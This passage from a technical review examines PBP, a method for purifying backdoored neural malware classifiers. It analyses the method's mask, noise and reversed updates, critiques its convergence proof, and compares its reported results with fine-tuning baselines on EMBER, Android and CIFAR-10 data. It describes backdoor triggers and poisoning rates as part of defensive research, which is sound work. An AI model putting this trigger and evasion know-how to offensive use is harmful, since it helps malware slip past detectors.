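$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \sum_{l}\Big(\lVert \mu_l - \tilde{\mu}_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma^2_l - \tilde{\sigma}^2_l\rVert_2\Big)$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ list the mean and variance of each unit in layer $l$ of the suspect network, and $\tilde{\mu}_l$ and $\tilde{\sigma}^2_l$ list the same for the new one. The sum covers the layers that have batch normalisation.

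Nguyen and colleagues reason that the new network learns ordinary classification from the labels and rebuilds the backdoor by imitating the suspect network. The weights that matter most in this process should therefore be the ones the backdoor depends on. In each layer, the defender ranks the weights by the size of their gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight affects the loss, and marks the top 5%. The new network learned from too little data to be a good classifier, so the defender discards it and keeps only the positions of the marked weights.

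Two arguments support marking such a small share. First, earlier research found that a few coordinates account for most of the gradient during training. Second, an attacker needs the network to stay accurate on ordinary files, which should confine the backdoor to a small part of the network.

The result is a mask $m$, a list with the entry −1 for each marked weight and 1 for each of the others. Nguyen and colleagues call it a neuron mask, but their formulas define an entry for each individual weight. Their Android network takes in 10,000 features and has hidden layers of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 units, with about 50 million weights in total. Five per cent of these is 2.5 million, of which about two million are in the first layer. That is an average of 500 for each of the layer's 4,000 units, so the mask could affect nearly every unit there without isolating any.

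### Phase two: noise and reversed updates

The defender now returns to the suspect network and adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise causes errors on the trusted files, and correcting them requires larger updates than plain fine-tuning would make.

Nguyen and colleagues found that adding noise and then fine-tuning as usual is not enough, because networks often return to the backdoored behaviour even when all the fine-tuning data are clean. They suggest that harmless files sharing features with the trigger can reinforce this behaviour. This is plausible for blended triggers, whose values come from real harmless programs, because training on such programs with their correct labels links those values to "harmless" again.

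PBP therefore alternates between two kinds of update. Both use the gradient of the cross-entropy on the trusted files. An ordinary update moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)$$

A masked update reverses the direction for the marked weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m \odot \nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)$$

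The following example has three weights, of which the third is marked, and a step size of $\eta = 0.1$. The numbers are invented.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 (marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect network | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| After noise | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at this point | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| After an ordinary update | 0.56 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gradient at the new point | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
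| After a masked update | 0.53 | −0.22 | 0.59 |

In the masked update, the first weight falls by 0.1 × 0.3 as usual. The third rises by 0.1 × 0.4, although ordinary gradient descent would lower it. Reversing the marked weights in every update would damage ordinary classification because the units depend on one another, so PBP alternates between masked and ordinary updates.

The method has three main settings.

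| Setting | Purpose | Values tested | Recommended or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Weight of the alignment loss | 0.0005 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Mask size | Share of weights marked | 0.1% to 15% | 5% |
| $\sigma$ | Strength of the noise | 0.05 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ on EMBER, with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a fine-tuning set of 10% of the training data. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 gave the lowest attack success rate. Stronger noise also lowered the attack success rate, but it increasingly reduced clean accuracy. A mask of 0.1% left the backdoor in place, and one of 15% damaged ordinary classification. As with ANP, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune these settings directly, and would have to trust the recommended ranges or tune the method on a known attack.

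After phase two, the defender can continue with ordinary updates alone. Twenty more passes over the fine-tuning set recovered part of the lost accuracy on the Android apps.

### What the reversed updates do

Nguyen and colleagues describe the reversal as a form of unlearning. They say the marked weights are the ones that helped the new network match the suspect network's activations, so reversing the updates to those weights should push the activations away from the backdoored state.

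The formula doesn't quite support this account. Phase two doesn't use the alignment loss, so the gradient it reverses is that of the cross-entropy on trusted files. Reversing it for a marked weight makes the network worse at classifying those files. This may also change the activations on triggered malware, but the update doesn't steer them in any particular direction.

The example above suggests another explanation. The marked weight began phase two at 0.60, fell to 0.55 and rose again to 0.59. If $g$ is a weight's gradient before the ordinary update and $g'$ its gradient before the masked one, the total change over the pair is

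$$-\eta\,(g + g') \quad \text{for an unmarked weight,} \qquad -\eta\,(g - g') \quad \text{for a marked one.}$$

When the gradient changes little between the two steps, the marked weights end up almost where they started, while the others move about twice as far as in a single update. Alternating the two steps one for one is therefore close to freezing the marked weights at their noisy values and retraining the rest of the network. On this reading, the noise damages the backdoor, and the reversal stops fine-tuning from repairing it. This fits the finding that stronger noise removes more of the backdoor. It also fits the failure of the smallest mask, which would let fine-tuning restore almost all the weights.

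How closely PBP follows this pattern depends on how often the masked update occurs. The convergence proof assumes that ordinary and masked updates strictly alternate, but the printed algorithm makes an ordinary update after every batch and a single masked update after every second pass through the data. With 60,000 EMBER files in batches of 512, ten passes would include about 1,180 ordinary updates and only five masked ones. Five reversed steps could hardly hold the marked weights in place, so the mask would matter much less than under strict alternation.

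The intended size of the noise is also unclear. Nguyen and colleagues call it small, yet recommend a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1.0. Weights in a layer with $n$ inputs usually start training at a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for a layer with 4,000 inputs. Unless the implementation scales the noise to the weights, noise of 0.5 would be around 30 times that size and would erase most of what the layer had learned. Phase two would then be close to training a new network from a random start.

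That possibility calls for comparing PBP with a network trained from scratch on the fine-tuning set alone, without the original poisoned data. With 60,000 trusted EMBER files, such a network might be reasonably accurate, but with under a thousand Android apps it would probably do worse. The five methods that Nguyen and colleagues compare with PBP all start from the backdoored network, so their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of PBP's steps from the benefit of starting almost afresh.

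### Whether the mask can locate the backdoor

The defender applies a mask made from one network to a different network. This needs justification, because two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. Unit 900 in the new network could do what unit 17 does in the suspect one, and marking the weights of unit 17 would then be pointless.

The alignment loss provides a partial answer. It compares units by position, so it pushes unit 17 of the new network towards the mean and variance of unit 17 in the suspect network. The inputs to the first layer also match, because each position in the feature vector has the same meaning for both networks. But a mean and a variance reveal little about what a unit responds to. For example, one unit might be active for apps with permission to use the camera and another for apps with permission to send text messages. If the two permissions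 are equally common, the units can have the same mean and variance even though they respond to different permissions. The problem is worse in later layers, because a weight there connects two hidden units and both have to match.

Testing the link takes little compute. A defender could repeat phase one from several random starts and compare the masks. Two random selections of 5% of the weights would share about 5% of their positions, so an overlap near that level would show that the mask depends mostly on chance. A high overlap would be weaker evidence for the link, since common features produce large gradients in any network. The most direct test is to run phase two with a random mask of the same size. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the mask, which shows that the number of marked weights matters, but not that phase one chooses the right ones.

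Another difficulty is that the new network learns from trusted files, which are not supposed to contain the trigger, so the information about the backdoor has to come from the suspect network's statistics. The paper's explanation describes these as the running means and variances that each batch-normalisation layer recorded during the original training, but its formula computes both networks' statistics from the current batch of trusted files.

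Recorded statistics can contain a trace of the poison. Suppose that a unit has mean $a$ and variance $s^2$ on clean files, and that poisoned files, which make up a share $p$ of the training data, raise its mean by $d$ without changing the variance within each group. Over all the training data, the unit then has

$$\text{mean} = a + p\,d, \qquad \text{variance} = s^2 + p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With $s = 1$, $d = 10$ and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the mean rises by only 0.05, but the variance rises from 1 to about 1.5. At a rate of 5%, the mean rises by 0.5 and the variance reaches 5.75. A strong backdoor neuron can therefore noticeably raise the variance even when few files are poisoned. The new network can match this variance without rebuilding the backdoor. It has no triggered files, so it can only produce the extra variance by responding more strongly to differences among clean files.

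If the statistics come from trusted batches instead, they don't contain this trace. A unit that outputs zero unless the trigger is present has a mean and variance of zero on clean files, just like a unit that never activates. The alignment loss could still pick up indirect effects, such as a slightly different response to files that share features with the trigger, but these are much weaker evidence than the recorded statistics could give. Anyone who reimplements PBP should therefore follow the code that Nguyen and colleagues released on where the statistics come from.

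The recorded version has its own weakness because it also picks up every other difference between the original training data and the fine-tuning set. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for harmless files has a mean of 0.5 on EMBER's balanced training data but 0.1 on a fine-tuning set in which a tenth of the files are malware. This gap of 0.4 is unrelated to poisoning, yet it is eight times the gap that the backdoor neuron above caused at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Newer malware or a different mix of families could have a similar effect.

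*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that purification methods in general work well when the defender has high-quality data from the same distribution as the training set, and significantly worse with data from other sources. It proposes Guided Input Calibration, which uses the suspect model to learn a transformation that brings the defender's samples closer to the original training data. For Drebin features, the transformation would have to keep every entry at 0 or 1.

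The paper's formula ranks the weights by the size of the gradient, but in their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues base the mask on the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. The two measures can rank weights quite differently. If a weight contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ to the loss, its gradient is $hw$ and its curvature is $h$. At $w = 0$, the gradient is zero however important the weight is, while the curvature is still $h$.

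The printed algorithm calculates the gradient once, after the new network has finished training. By then, successful training has brought most gradients close to zero, so the ranking may largely reflect which files happened to be in the last batch. Adding up gradients throughout training, or using the curvature, would avoid this problem.

Whichever measure the defender uses, it combines ordinary classification with alignment, so a weight can enter the mask because it is important for telling malware from harmless files, even if it has no connection with the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because they look for weights that serve both purposes. To separate the two, a defender could also train a new network without the alignment loss and mark only weights whose importance rises when alignment is included.

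Triggers made of rare features remain a problem, as they are for plain fine-tuning, because the first-layer weights of features missing from the fine-tuning set receive no gradient. Phase one therefore provides no basis for marking these weights. In phase two, only the noise changes them directly, although retraining can still change how later layers process their effects.

### The convergence theorem

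Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that phase two converges, meaning that the weights eventually settle down. The theorem requires the step size to satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{1}{\lVert H\rVert_2}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the fine-tuning set, taken at the noisy weights where phase two begins. The norm $\lVert H\rVert_2$ is the strongest curvature in any direction, whether upwards or downwards. For the step size of 0.004 that they used on EMBER, it would have to be below 250.

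The proof replaces the gradient with a linear approximation around the starting point. It also reverses the sign of the whole gradient at every other step, whereas PBP reverses it only for the marked weights. Let $u$ be the difference between the current weights and a point where the approximate gradient is zero. A step uphill multiplies $u$ by $I + \eta H$ and a step downhill multiplies it by $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Together they give

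$$u \;\leftarrow\; (I - \eta H)(I + \eta H)\,u = (I - \eta^2 H^2)\,u$$

Under the theorem's condition, each pair of steps shrinks $u$ in every direction where the loss curves, and the weights approach the point where the gradient is zero. The argument fails in a direction where the loss slopes without curving. The gradient is constant in that direction, so the weights move back and forth by the same amount indefinitely. The condition on $\eta$ doesn't exclude this case, so the proof is incomplete even for the simplified procedure.

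The change from reversing some weights to reversing all of them is more serious. An example is a single unmarked weight with the loss $-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$. The curvature has size 1, so a step size of 0.5 satisfies the condition. A downhill step multiplies $w$ by 1.5 and an uphill step multiplies it by 0.5. In the proof's procedure, each pair of steps multiplies $w$ by 0.75, so the weight converges to zero, where the loss is highest. In PBP itself, both steps go downhill for an unmarked weight, so each pair multiplies $w$ by 2.25 and the weight moves steadily away from zero. Training should move a weight away from a maximum, but the theorem predicts the opposite.

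The linear approximation is another problem because it is reliable only near the starting point, and the noise is meant to force large updates that move the weights away from that point. The proof also uses the same data at every step, while the algorithm uses different batches.

Even a complete proof of convergence would not show that the backdoor is gone. The weights can converge wherever the gradient on the trusted files is zero, and the original backdoored network is already close to such a point. Without the noise, phase two could start there and barely change the weights, leaving the backdoor intact. The theorem has no term for the trigger, so evidence of removal has to come from measured attack success rates.

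## Purification experiments on malware classifiers

Most experimental evidence on repairing malware classifiers comes from the paper that introduced PBP. Nguyen and colleagues planted backdoors in neural networks that classify Windows and Android files, repaired them with PBP and five kinds of fine-tuning, and measured attack success and clean accuracy before and after.

The Windows experiments used EMBER and explanation-guided poisoning with a blended trigger. The Android experiments used the AndroZoo sample and the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, with a trigger that protects the Kuguo family. Both sets of experiments added the trigger directly to the feature vectors, which avoided the need to build working programs. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The Windows and Android networks had the same three dense hidden layers. The defender normally had a fine-tuning set of 10% of the training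 data, or about 10,000 apps for Android.

The five baselines differ mainly in how they treat the network's last layer.

| Method | Last layer at the start | Layers that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Kept | All |
| Linear probing | Kept | Only the last |
| FT-init | Reset to random values | All |
| FE-tuning | Reset to random values, then frozen | All except the last |
| Feature Shift Tuning (FST) | Reset to random values | All, with the last layer pushed away from its old weights |

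### Results on Windows and Android files

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the 10% fine-tuning set.

| Data | Poisoning rate | No repair | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 17.8 |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 15.4 |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 17.8 |
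| EMBER | 5% | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 17.6 |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.9 | 81.5 | 98.7 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 81.1 | 3.8 |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 13.3 |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.5 | 100 | 98.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 56.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

On EMBER, attack success was slightly higher after repair than before it in all 20 combinations of baseline and poisoning rate. PBP reduced attack success to between 15% and 18% at every poisoning rate. Its results at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 2% agree to two decimal places in both attack success and clean accuracy. Separate runs rarely match so closely, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

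PBP's repair lowered clean accuracy on EMBER from about 99.0% to 96.5%, or from about 2,000 errors to 7,000 on the 200,000 test files. The baselines kept their accuracy at 99% or above, which suggests that they hardly changed the network. The comparison is therefore between repairs that lost different amounts of accuracy. Wu and Wang found on image networks that fine-tuning with larger steps removes more of a backdoor and loses more accuracy. The same might be true here, but Nguyen and colleagues list only one step size for each dataset. They also compared PBP only with forms of fine-tuning, so the results don't show how it compares with pruning or with adversarial unlearning such as I-BAU.

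The paper's abstract describes a fall in attack success from 100% to almost 0%. That fairly describes the best Android results but not the EMBER results, where about one in six files containing the trigger still evaded detection.

On the Android apps, PBP left attack success between 0.9% and 13.3%, and clean accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 96.8%. Two baselines, FST and FE-tuning, removed the backdoor completely at a poisoning rate of 2%, with almost no loss of accuracy, and FST nearly did so at 5%. Both failed at 0.5% and 1%, which are rates attackers are more likely to achieve.

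It was also hard to predict when the baselines would succeed. At a poisoning rate of 5%, FT-init left an attack success rate of 99.8% with a fine-tuning set of 1% of the training data, 0% with sets of 2% and 5%, and 99.9% with a set of 10%. FST improved more steadily with more trusted data. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it left an attack success rate of about 70% with the two smaller sets and less than 1% with the two larger ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate couldn't tell which of these outcomes had occurred.

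### Why the hidden backdoor was easier to remove

Yang and colleagues found Jigsaw Puzzle much harder to detect than explanation-guided poisoning, but Nguyen and colleagues found it easier to remove. These results are compatible because detection and removal depend on different things.

MNTD, the detector in those tests, probably missed Jigsaw Puzzle because the detector's inputs rarely activated the backdoor. Removal depends on what the network learns from the trusted files. On EMBER, those files can reinforce the backdoor because the blended trigger's values also occur in harmless programs. This would explain why attack success rose slightly under every baseline.

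Clean data do not support the Kuguo trigger in this way. A clean Android network detects nearly all the triggered malware, so the link exists only because of the poisoned apps. The backdoor's weights must also be delicately balanced so that the trigger outweighs Kuguo's malicious features but, ideally, not those of other malware. Adding noise or resetting the last layer could easily upset this balance. Ordinary fine-tuning and linear probing do not disturb the network in either way, and they left the Android backdoor about as strong as before or stronger.

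However, the reversal may partly come from the data. Yang and colleagues tested detection of both attacks on the same Android apps, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tested removal of each attack on a different dataset. They never tried to remove an explanation-guided backdoor from an Android classifier, or a family-targeted one from a Windows classifier.

### What PBP needs from the trusted files

Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the fine-tuning set for the Android apps. The smallest set, 1% of the training data, had 983 apps, about 80 of which would be malware at the usual proportions. The middle columns of the table give the attack success rate after PBP at each poisoning rate.

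| Fine-tuning set | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 91.3–95.7% |
| 2% | 18.4% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 93.6–96.5% |
| 5% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 8.2% | 96.3–96.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 96.6–96.9% |

More trusted data clearly improved accuracy. With the smallest set, accuracy fell as low as 91.3%, barely above the 90% a model would get by calling every app harmless. But attack success was higher on average with the largest set (5.7%) than with the smallest (2.1%).

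The number of training steps may be the reason. In batches of 256, ten passes through 983 apps make about 40 ordinary updates, while ten passes through the 10% set make about 390. If PBP's noise does much of the damage to the backdoor, a short retraining would restore both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy only partly. This is a guess, because the rows also started from different networks. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, for instance, attack success before the repair was 82.9% in the tests with the smallest set and 96.3% in those with the 2% set. Nguyen and colleagues also report that repeated runs of PBP varied less when the fine-tuning set was larger, a benefit that the single values in the table don't show.

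The share of malware in the fine-tuning set also matters. The next experiment used a poisoning rate of 5% and kept the total size of the set constant.

| Data | Malicious files per harmless file | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 0.01 | 49.2% | 96.1% |
| AndroZoo | 0.04 | 0.1% | 96.9% |
| AndroZoo | 0.08 (about the original ratio) | 0.9% | 96.9% |
| AndroZoo | 0.15 | 0.1% | 97.3% |
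| EMBER | 0.10 | 35.0% | 83.2% |
| EMBER | 0.20 | 21.3% | 94.0% |
| EMBER | 0.60 | 29.0% | 95.9% |
| EMBER | 1.00 (the original ratio) | 17.6% | 96.4% |

PBP worked best when the ratio was near that of the original training data or, for Android, when there was somewhat more malware. A buyer may not know the original ratio. The proportion of malicious samples seems to matter more than their number. At a ratio of 0.01, the Android set would have had about 100 malicious apps, and half of the attack survived. The set of 983 apps had fewer, about 80, but they made up a larger share, and PBP reduced attack success to 0.8% at the same poisoning rate.

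Nguyen and colleagues tested how many malware families the defender needs. The Android training data contain 323 families, and the usual fine-tuning set covers about 97 of them. When the fine-tuning set contained only three families, attack success after PBP was 100%. With about 30 families it was 0.6%, and with half of the 323 families it was 0%. They conclude that PBP fails when the malware in the fine-tuning set is too uniform.

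But they describe deleting families without replacing the deleted apps. The usual set has about eight malicious apps per family, so three families would leave about 25 malicious apps among 9,000 harmless ones. That is a ratio of roughly 0.003, even lower than the one at which half of the attack survived. Thirty families would give a ratio of nearly 0.03, close to the range where PBP works. The shortage of malware could therefore explain the whole result, even if variety has no effect. Testing the effect of variety separately would require changing the number of families while keeping the number of malicious apps fixed.

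It also matters whether the trusted set includes the family that the backdoor protects. On average, a 10% set contains about 190 Kuguo apps and a 1% set about 19. For a family as small as Mobisec, even a 10% set would contain only about three apps on average. Nguyen and colleagues picked the families to delete at random and don't report whether Kuguo was one of them. If Kuguo was missing from the set of 30, the low attack success there would be good evidence that a defender can remove a family-targeted backdoor without samples of the protected family. Tests on small families would be even more informative.

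PBP does not need trusted files that the network wasn't trained on. With a poisoning rate of 5%, Nguyen and colleagues replaced 20% to 100% of the fine-tuning set with files from the original training data. Attack success on the Android apps stayed at 0.03%, and on EMBER it ranged from 12.9% to 17.4%, slightly lower than with entirely new files. However, all the files came from the same two collections as the training data. None of the PBP experiments uses trusted files from a later year or another source, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* found that such files weaken purification methods in general.

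### Network size and further training

Nguyen and colleagues trained four Android networks of different sizes with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. After repair with PBP, the attack success rate was 14.6% in the smallest network, which had 22 million weights, and between 3.8% and 8.9% in the others, which had 50 to 120 million. The backdoor was also strongest in the smallest network before the repair, so these results don't show that larger networks are easier to clean.

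The PBP paper also tests the method on a convolutional network. Attack success fell from 67–100% to 1.6–4.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 99.1% to 97.8%. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test. The result would be a large improvement on the dense network's 15–18% attack success if the dataset was EMBER, but would add little if it was Android data.

Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost during PBP by training the repaired Android networks for 20 more passes on the same trusted apps, without noise or reversed updates.

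| Poisoning rate | Accuracy after PBP | Accuracy after further training | Attack success after PBP | Attack success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The extra training recovered between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points, and a clean network reached 98.5%. Attack success fell further at three of the poisoning rates and rose by about two points at the lowest. This is encouraging because fine-tuning on trusted data could have brought the backdoor back. But the test covered only the Android apps. EMBER would have been a harder test, because every form of fine-tuning made the backdoor slightly stronger there.

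### The same repairs on images

Nguyen and colleagues also tested PBP and FST on CIFAR-10, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG19, and the same four poisoning rates. They used three attacks, BadNets, Blend and SIG. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the image and is designed to work without changing any labels. Each entry in the table is the range of attack success over the four poisoning rates.

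| Data and network | Attack | No repair | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 92–97% | 0.6–1.2% | 1.1–2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIG | 88–98% | 0.1–2.0% | 0.1–8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Blend | 95–100% | 1.6–11.2% | 3.4–4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | BadNets | 84–94% | 1.5–2.6% | 2.0–3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | SIG | 77–94% | 6.2–17.1% | 0.7–4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Blend | 95–99% | 24.0–29.1% | 4.6–10.3% |
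| AndroZoo, dense | Jigsaw Puzzle | 83–100% | 0.0–98.8% | 0.9–13.3% |
| EMBER, dense | Explanation-guided | 99% | 99.6–99.8% | 15.4–17.8% |

On ResNet-18, FST was slightly better than PBP, with an average attack success rate of 2.4% against 3.1%. On VGG19, PBP was clearly better, with 3.9% against 13.3%. Both methods reduced accuracy by about the same amount, two to three percentage points on ResNet-18 and four to five on VGG19.

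FST was nearly perfect on ResNet-18 but useless on EMBER. A defender who chose a method by its results on images would have had good reason to pick FST. PBP transferred much better, but it left more of the attack in place on EMBER than in any of the image tests.

### Which difference between the fields matters

The image and malware experiments differ in network architecture, number of classes, feature type and how the attacker chooses the trigger. FST sometimes worked on the Android apps, which rules out some simple explanations for its failure on EMBER.

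The Android networks have dense layers like the EMBER ones, but FST still cut attack success to 2% or less at the higher poisoning rates. Dense layers alone therefore can't explain the failure. Architecture does have some effect, since FST did worse on VGG19 than on ResNet-18. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because VGG19 uses several layers to turn its features into a verdict, while FST acts directly on only the last one.

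The number of classes isn't the explanation either, since the Android classifiers also have only two. Yes-or-no features are an even less likely cause. If they were the cause, FST should have done worse on Android than on Windows, where many features are numbers with a wide range.

This leaves the trigger as the most plausible cause. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an image attacker has to make the network build an internal representation of the trigger, which FST can then shift, whereas a malware attacker works directly with the extracted features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Jigsaw Puzzle trigger is also made of extracted features and FST removed it in some runs. More likely, the EMBER trigger is hard to remove because its values are real evidence of harmless software. A patch in the corner of a photograph isn't evidence of whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry,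 so clean images don't reinforce it.

The experiments can't confirm this, because only EMBER received the explanation-guided trigger. Any effect of the trigger is mixed up with the effects of other properties of the Windows data, including the scale of the features, the equal class sizes and the larger steps used in fine-tuning. A better experiment would keep EMBER and the network fixed and change only the trigger, for example to the rare values that Tian and colleagues used, which a clean network doesn't treat as signs of harmless software. If FST removed that backdoor, the original trigger's values would be the likely cause of FST's earlier failure. However, Tian and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on clean files did not remove such a backdoor from an EMBER network, which suggests that a backdoor can be hard to remove even when its trigger isn't genuine evidence of harmlessness.

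*RAMP*, a paper by other researchers, reports a similar result from applying Fine-Pruning to two convolutional networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. The attack modified harmless files so that they resembled malware to the network, then added a trigger of random bytes in a little-used part of the file header. Although the networks were convolutional and the trigger was an arbitrary pattern, like those in image attacks, Fine-Pruning lowered attack success on MalConv by only about seven percentage points, to 88.6%. On a more resistant version of the network, where the attack was much weaker from the start, the success rate after Fine-Pruning was 14.9%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case.

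The same method can work far better on image classifiers. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, applied it to 14 separately backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Pruning 30% or 40% of the channels and then fine-tuning left average attack success rates of 1.6% and 1.4%, respectively. Plain fine-tuning with a large step size left 1.8%. When only 20% of the channels were pruned, the average rose to 6.2% and the worst case to 31.8%.

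*RAMP* attributes Fine-Pruning's poor result on MalConv to the backdoor not being confined to the few idle channels that the method targets. This is plausible, because the poisoned files had been altered to activate the network's ordinary malware features along with the trigger. But Fine-Pruning is inconsistent on images too, and it did badly on traffic signs in tests by Iwahana and colleagues. The gap between 1.4% and 88.6% reflects differences in data, attack, network and settings, so it can't be read as the effect of moving from images to malware.

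### Independent checks

No independent replication of PBP appears to have been published, though one could exist among the papers that cite it. The closest thing to a replication is the artifact review at the conference where the paper appeared, in which a committee evaluated an earlier version of the code. The code's own test counts a run as successful if PBP leaves a lower attack success rate than the baselines. Such a review can confirm that the software works roughly as described, but it uses the same data, attacks and settings.

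The experiments would be easy to replicate. Nguyen and colleagues have released the code and processed data, and they estimate about 20 minutes of computing for the EMBER experiment and an hour for the Android one. A replication would also settle some doubtful entries. In the Android results for the 2% fine-tuning set at a 0.5% poisoning rate, each of the five baselines has an attack success rate identical to its clean accuracy, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

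No other purification method designed for malware classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Work on defending these classifiers has concentrated on earlier stages. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, for example, cites malware defences that clean the training data or change the training procedure.

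## What the scores show and what they leave out

On EMBER, PBP cut the attack success rate from about 99% to about 17%. Removing the backdoor accounts for only part of that fall, because the same trigger also gets much of the malware past a network trained only on clean data. The attack success rate on such a network is the clean-model baseline.

### The clean-model baseline

Nguyen and colleagues list a baseline of 0.01% for the Android apps, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the evasion there. For EMBER they list 70.19%, which is high because the blended trigger imitates harmless software. Poisoning adds about 29 percentage points to that baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that almost 90% of the triggered EMBER files evade a clean network, and they don't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, poisoning adds only about 10 points.

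A repair that exactly undid the poisoning would bring the EMBER network back to about 70%. The share of the poisoning's effect that remains after a repair is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The share is 1 if the repair achieved nothing and 0 if the network is now exactly as vulnerable as a clean one. For the Android apps at a poisoning rate of 1%, it is (13.26 − 0.01)/(99.90 − 0.01), or 0.13. For EMBER at a rate of 5%, it is (17.58 − 70.19)/(99.43 − 70.19), or −1.8. A value so far below zero means that PBP did something other than remove the backdoor, perhaps in addition to removing it.

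PBP may have made the network rely less on the harmless-looking values in the trigger. This would help the defender, but the same change would work just as well on a network without a backdoor.

Alternatively, PBP may have shifted the network's decisions towards "malicious" for all files. Let $s(x)$ be the malware score that the network gives a file, and $t$ the threshold at which it classifies the file as malicious. Then

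$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = P\big(s(\varphi(x)) < t \mid \text{malware}\big), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = P\big(s(x) \ge t \mid \text{harmless}\big)$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. Lowering $t$ reduces attack success and raises the false positive rate, and raising all the scores has the same effect. A defender could get this result by changing a single number, with the backdoor still in place.

Nguyen and colleagues give some evidence of a shift. They attribute the lost accuracy to the purified network classifying harmless files as malware, and they write that its decision boundary extends beyond a clean network's. On EMBER, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, their figures imply a false positive rate of about 1% before the repair. If PBP left the detection of ordinary malware unchanged, the fall in accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6% corresponds to a false positive rate of nearly 6%. The clean network's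 70% and the purified network's 17% therefore come from very different operating points.

Applying PBP to a clean network as well as a backdoored one would help to separate these explanations. The experimenter would then set each network's threshold to give the same false positive rate, say 1%. The table gives the expected attack success rates on EMBER.

| What PBP did | Purified clean network | Purified backdoored network |
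|---|---|---|
| Only removed the backdoor | About 70% | About 70% |
| Only shifted the decisions | About 70% | About 99% |
| Hardened the network and removed the backdoor | Well below 70% | About the same as the purified clean network |
| Hardened the network but left the backdoor | Well below 70% | Clearly higher than the purified clean network |

Nguyen and colleagues report no such test, but their Android results partly answer the question. At the lowest poisoning rate, further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, so most of the extra false alarms must have disappeared, yet attack success stayed below 6%. If PBP had only shifted the decisions, correcting the shift should also have restored the attack. PBP therefore probably weakened the backdoor itself on Android, but whether it did so on EMBER is unknown.

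### Counting the false alarms

Clean accuracy can hide a large rise in false alarms when most files are harmless. The Android network repaired with the smallest fine-tuning set, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, is an example. The calculation below uses published figures, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report its result.

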